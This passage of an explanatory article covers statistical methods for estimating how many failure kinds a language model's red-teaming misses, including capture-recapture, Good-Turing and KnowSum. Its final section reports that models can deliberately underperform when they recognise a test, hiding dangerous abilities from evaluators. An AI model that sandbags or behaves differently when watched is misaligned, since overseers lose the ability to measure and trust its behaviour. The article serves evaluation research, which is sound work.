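The results also depend on how reviewers sort the failures, just as estimates from overlapping lists depend on matching. Suppose ten of the 30 kinds seen once are unusual versions of common ones. Merging them with the common ones leaves 20 kinds seen once, which lowers the chance of a new kind from 7.5% to 5% and the estimated total from 105 kinds to 70.

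### What KnowSum shows about models' knowledge

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a related method, KnowSum, to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged names that led to the same page, and counted how often each theorem came up.

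Including the missing theorems changed the ranking of some models. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. More of GPT-4o's theorems had come up only a few times, which suggested that it had more left to name.

KnowSum estimates how many new items would appear if the researchers collected t times as many additional answers. The basic formula, called Good-Toulmin, is:

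new kinds = t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − t⁴ × f4 + ...

Suppose that in the example with 400 failures, five kinds occurred three times and three kinds occurred four times. For another 400 failures, t is 1 and the first four terms give 30 − 10 + 5 − 3 = 22 new kinds. For another 1,200, t is 3 and the same terms give 90 − 90 + 135 − 243 = −108, which is impossible. KnowSum uses a smoothed version that gives the later terms less weight, so it can make estimates for larger samples.

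Li and colleagues checked the estimates by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one to three times the size of the rest. But they report totals for 100 times as many answers, far beyond the range they checked.

Some of those totals can't be right. For Mistral-7B, the estimate is 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all types, which should include those 1,723. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash include more theorems than mathematical concepts, even though theorems count as mathematical concepts. Errors like these could easily change a ranking.

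The study doesn't show that the method would work for harms. Reviewers can look up a theorem, but no database lists all the ways a model can hurt someone, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a manipulative answer is a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues limit KnowSum to items that are easy to count and verify, and describe less structured knowledge as an open problem. They also found that clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised the estimated totals. An estimate from one set of prompts therefore covers only the failures those prompts can bring out.

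### When testers find the same failures

If several people have tested a system separately, the overlap between their findings can also provide an estimate of the total number of problems. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the idea in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who in 1992 treated the defects found by each inspector as one capture. If one inspector finds 20 defects, another finds 15 and they share ten, the two-list estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

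Geer (2015) applied the method to computer security in a column on whether patching software is worthwhile. An estimate of the remaining flaws is useful here because fixing ten helps a lot if there are 20 but hardly at all if there are 2,000.

Red teams often begin with the same well-known tricks, which makes the estimate of how many failures they missed too low. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure. Twenty are obvious, and each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are obscure, with a 5% chance each. Each team finds 22 kinds on average, 18 obvious and four obscure, and the teams have an average of 16.4 in common. The estimated total is 22 × 22 / 16.4, or about 30 kinds. The teams have found about 28 between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when the actual number is about 72.

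More teams with the same habits would mostly find the same 20 kinds again. A team that works differently helps more, for example by reading user complaints or searching the model's internal activity. For the same reason, adding a different kind of record made the estimates accurate in the experiment on agent logs.

Splitting the work between teams causes the opposite error. If one team looks for cyberattacks and the other for medical harm, their findings may barely overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes this problem in an earlier attempt to count links between pieces of mathematics. One search found citations by label and the other by name. Authors only need to cite a result one way, which reduced the overlap and pushed the estimate up. Some links were also easier to find than others, which pushed it down. The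 researchers had no true count, so they couldn't tell how far off the estimate was.

Model-run tests make it easy to repeat a search many times. Theodoro cites a 2026 study by Hirashima that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a model's security audit of a web application is. The model examines the application through several "lenses", and each lens counts as one capture. If the same model applies every lens, though, it may overlook the same flaws each time, and the audit will look more complete than it is.

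Repeating a test under identical conditions has the same weakness. Snyk, a software security company, ran six scanning set-ups, mostly language models, five times each on ten small applications. Repeats can show which findings appear every time and which appear only once, but five runs of one model can't reveal a type of flaw that the model never detects.

Models also produce false reports of flaws. These inflate the estimate, just as hoaxes on a hospital's list of assaults do, so people have to check the findings before comparing them.

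Comparing which harmful outputs each judge caught is no more reliable a way to estimate how many they all missed. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes despite coming from different families. The correction for similar prompts gives the same result if the correlation between judges is about 0.44.

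Theodoro also cites Kansal, who in 2026 used overlaps between model judges to estimate the number of errors in a set of labels. The estimated ranges contained the true number as often as they should, but they were too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found. A developer whose ranges are this wide learns more by having people check a random sample of the outputs.

### Testers who follow up on what they find

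Good red-teamers adjust and retry tricks that almost work, and drop those that don't work at all. This makes them better at finding failures, but their attempts are no longer random draws, so the formulas above don't apply.

Suppose, in the example with 60 kinds of failure, the testers try a small variation on each of the 30 kinds seen once, and each variation also fails. There are now 430 failures, and every kind has occurred at least twice. Good-Turing now gives a 0% chance of a new kind, and Chao1 estimates that none are missing, even though the model hasn't changed and the testers have found no new kinds.

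A reward scheme can make the estimates too high. If a developer pays only for the first report of each failure, testers have no reason to report one they know has already been reported. Almost every kind of failure will then appear exactly once in the data. Good-Turing will put the chance that the next failure is a new kind near 100%, and Chao1 will divide by a very small number, because its divisor depends on how many kinds appear exactly twice.

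The rule of three also fails when each prompt depends on earlier ones. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. A new trial requires a different person or random seed and no shared information. If ten such campaigns of 100 prompts each produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another campaign would succeed is about 26%. Treating the 1,000 prompts as separate trials would give a limit of 0.3%.

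A red-team campaign can still provide much stronger evidence than a single prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled red team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the team had a 10% chance of failing if the model was dangerous and a 90% chance if it was safe. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

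A failed campaign is informative because the two success rates differ. A team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones provides little evidence, because its attacks work on almost any model. A developer can estimate a team's success rate against dangerous models by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. The success rate against safe models is harder to establish, because someone first has to be sure that a model is safe.

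### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Kaur reports that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. This can hide a dangerous ability from testers, and statistical corrections based on the test results will not reveal it.

Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it fails to recognise 500 and causes harm in about five of those. The measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the true one. If the model recognises every test, even a million tests will show no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.0003% on the harm rate, although the rate in real use is still 1%.

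This is a sampling problem, because the tests leave out the situations in which the model causes harm. Similarly, some assaults at home have no chance of reaching either the police or a hospital. Comparing several red teams wouldn't help, because the model would behave well for all of them. Good-Turing estimation wouldn't help either, because it relies on the kinds of failure seen exactly once, and these can't include a kind that never occurs in a test.

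Testers could correct the rate if they knew which tests the model had recognised. In the example, they would set aside the 9,500 recognised tests and use the other 500, which give the correct rate of 1%. But they usually can't tell, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They would also have to assume that the tests it didn't recognise were otherwise typical of real use.

Adding more varied tests may be less reassuring than it seems. Kaur argues that if a model decides how to behave by first judging whether it is in a test, all the results depend on that one judgment. Ten different evaluations may then provide little more evidence than one. Measuring a red team's success against a known dangerous model has a similar flaw. If the new model hides its abilities and the known one doesn't, the measurement will overstate how capable the red team is against the new model.

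Tests that closely resemble real use should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but testers can't confirm from the results alone that the model didn't recognise them. The most direct check is to review a random sample of real conversations after release, although any harm in it will already have happened.
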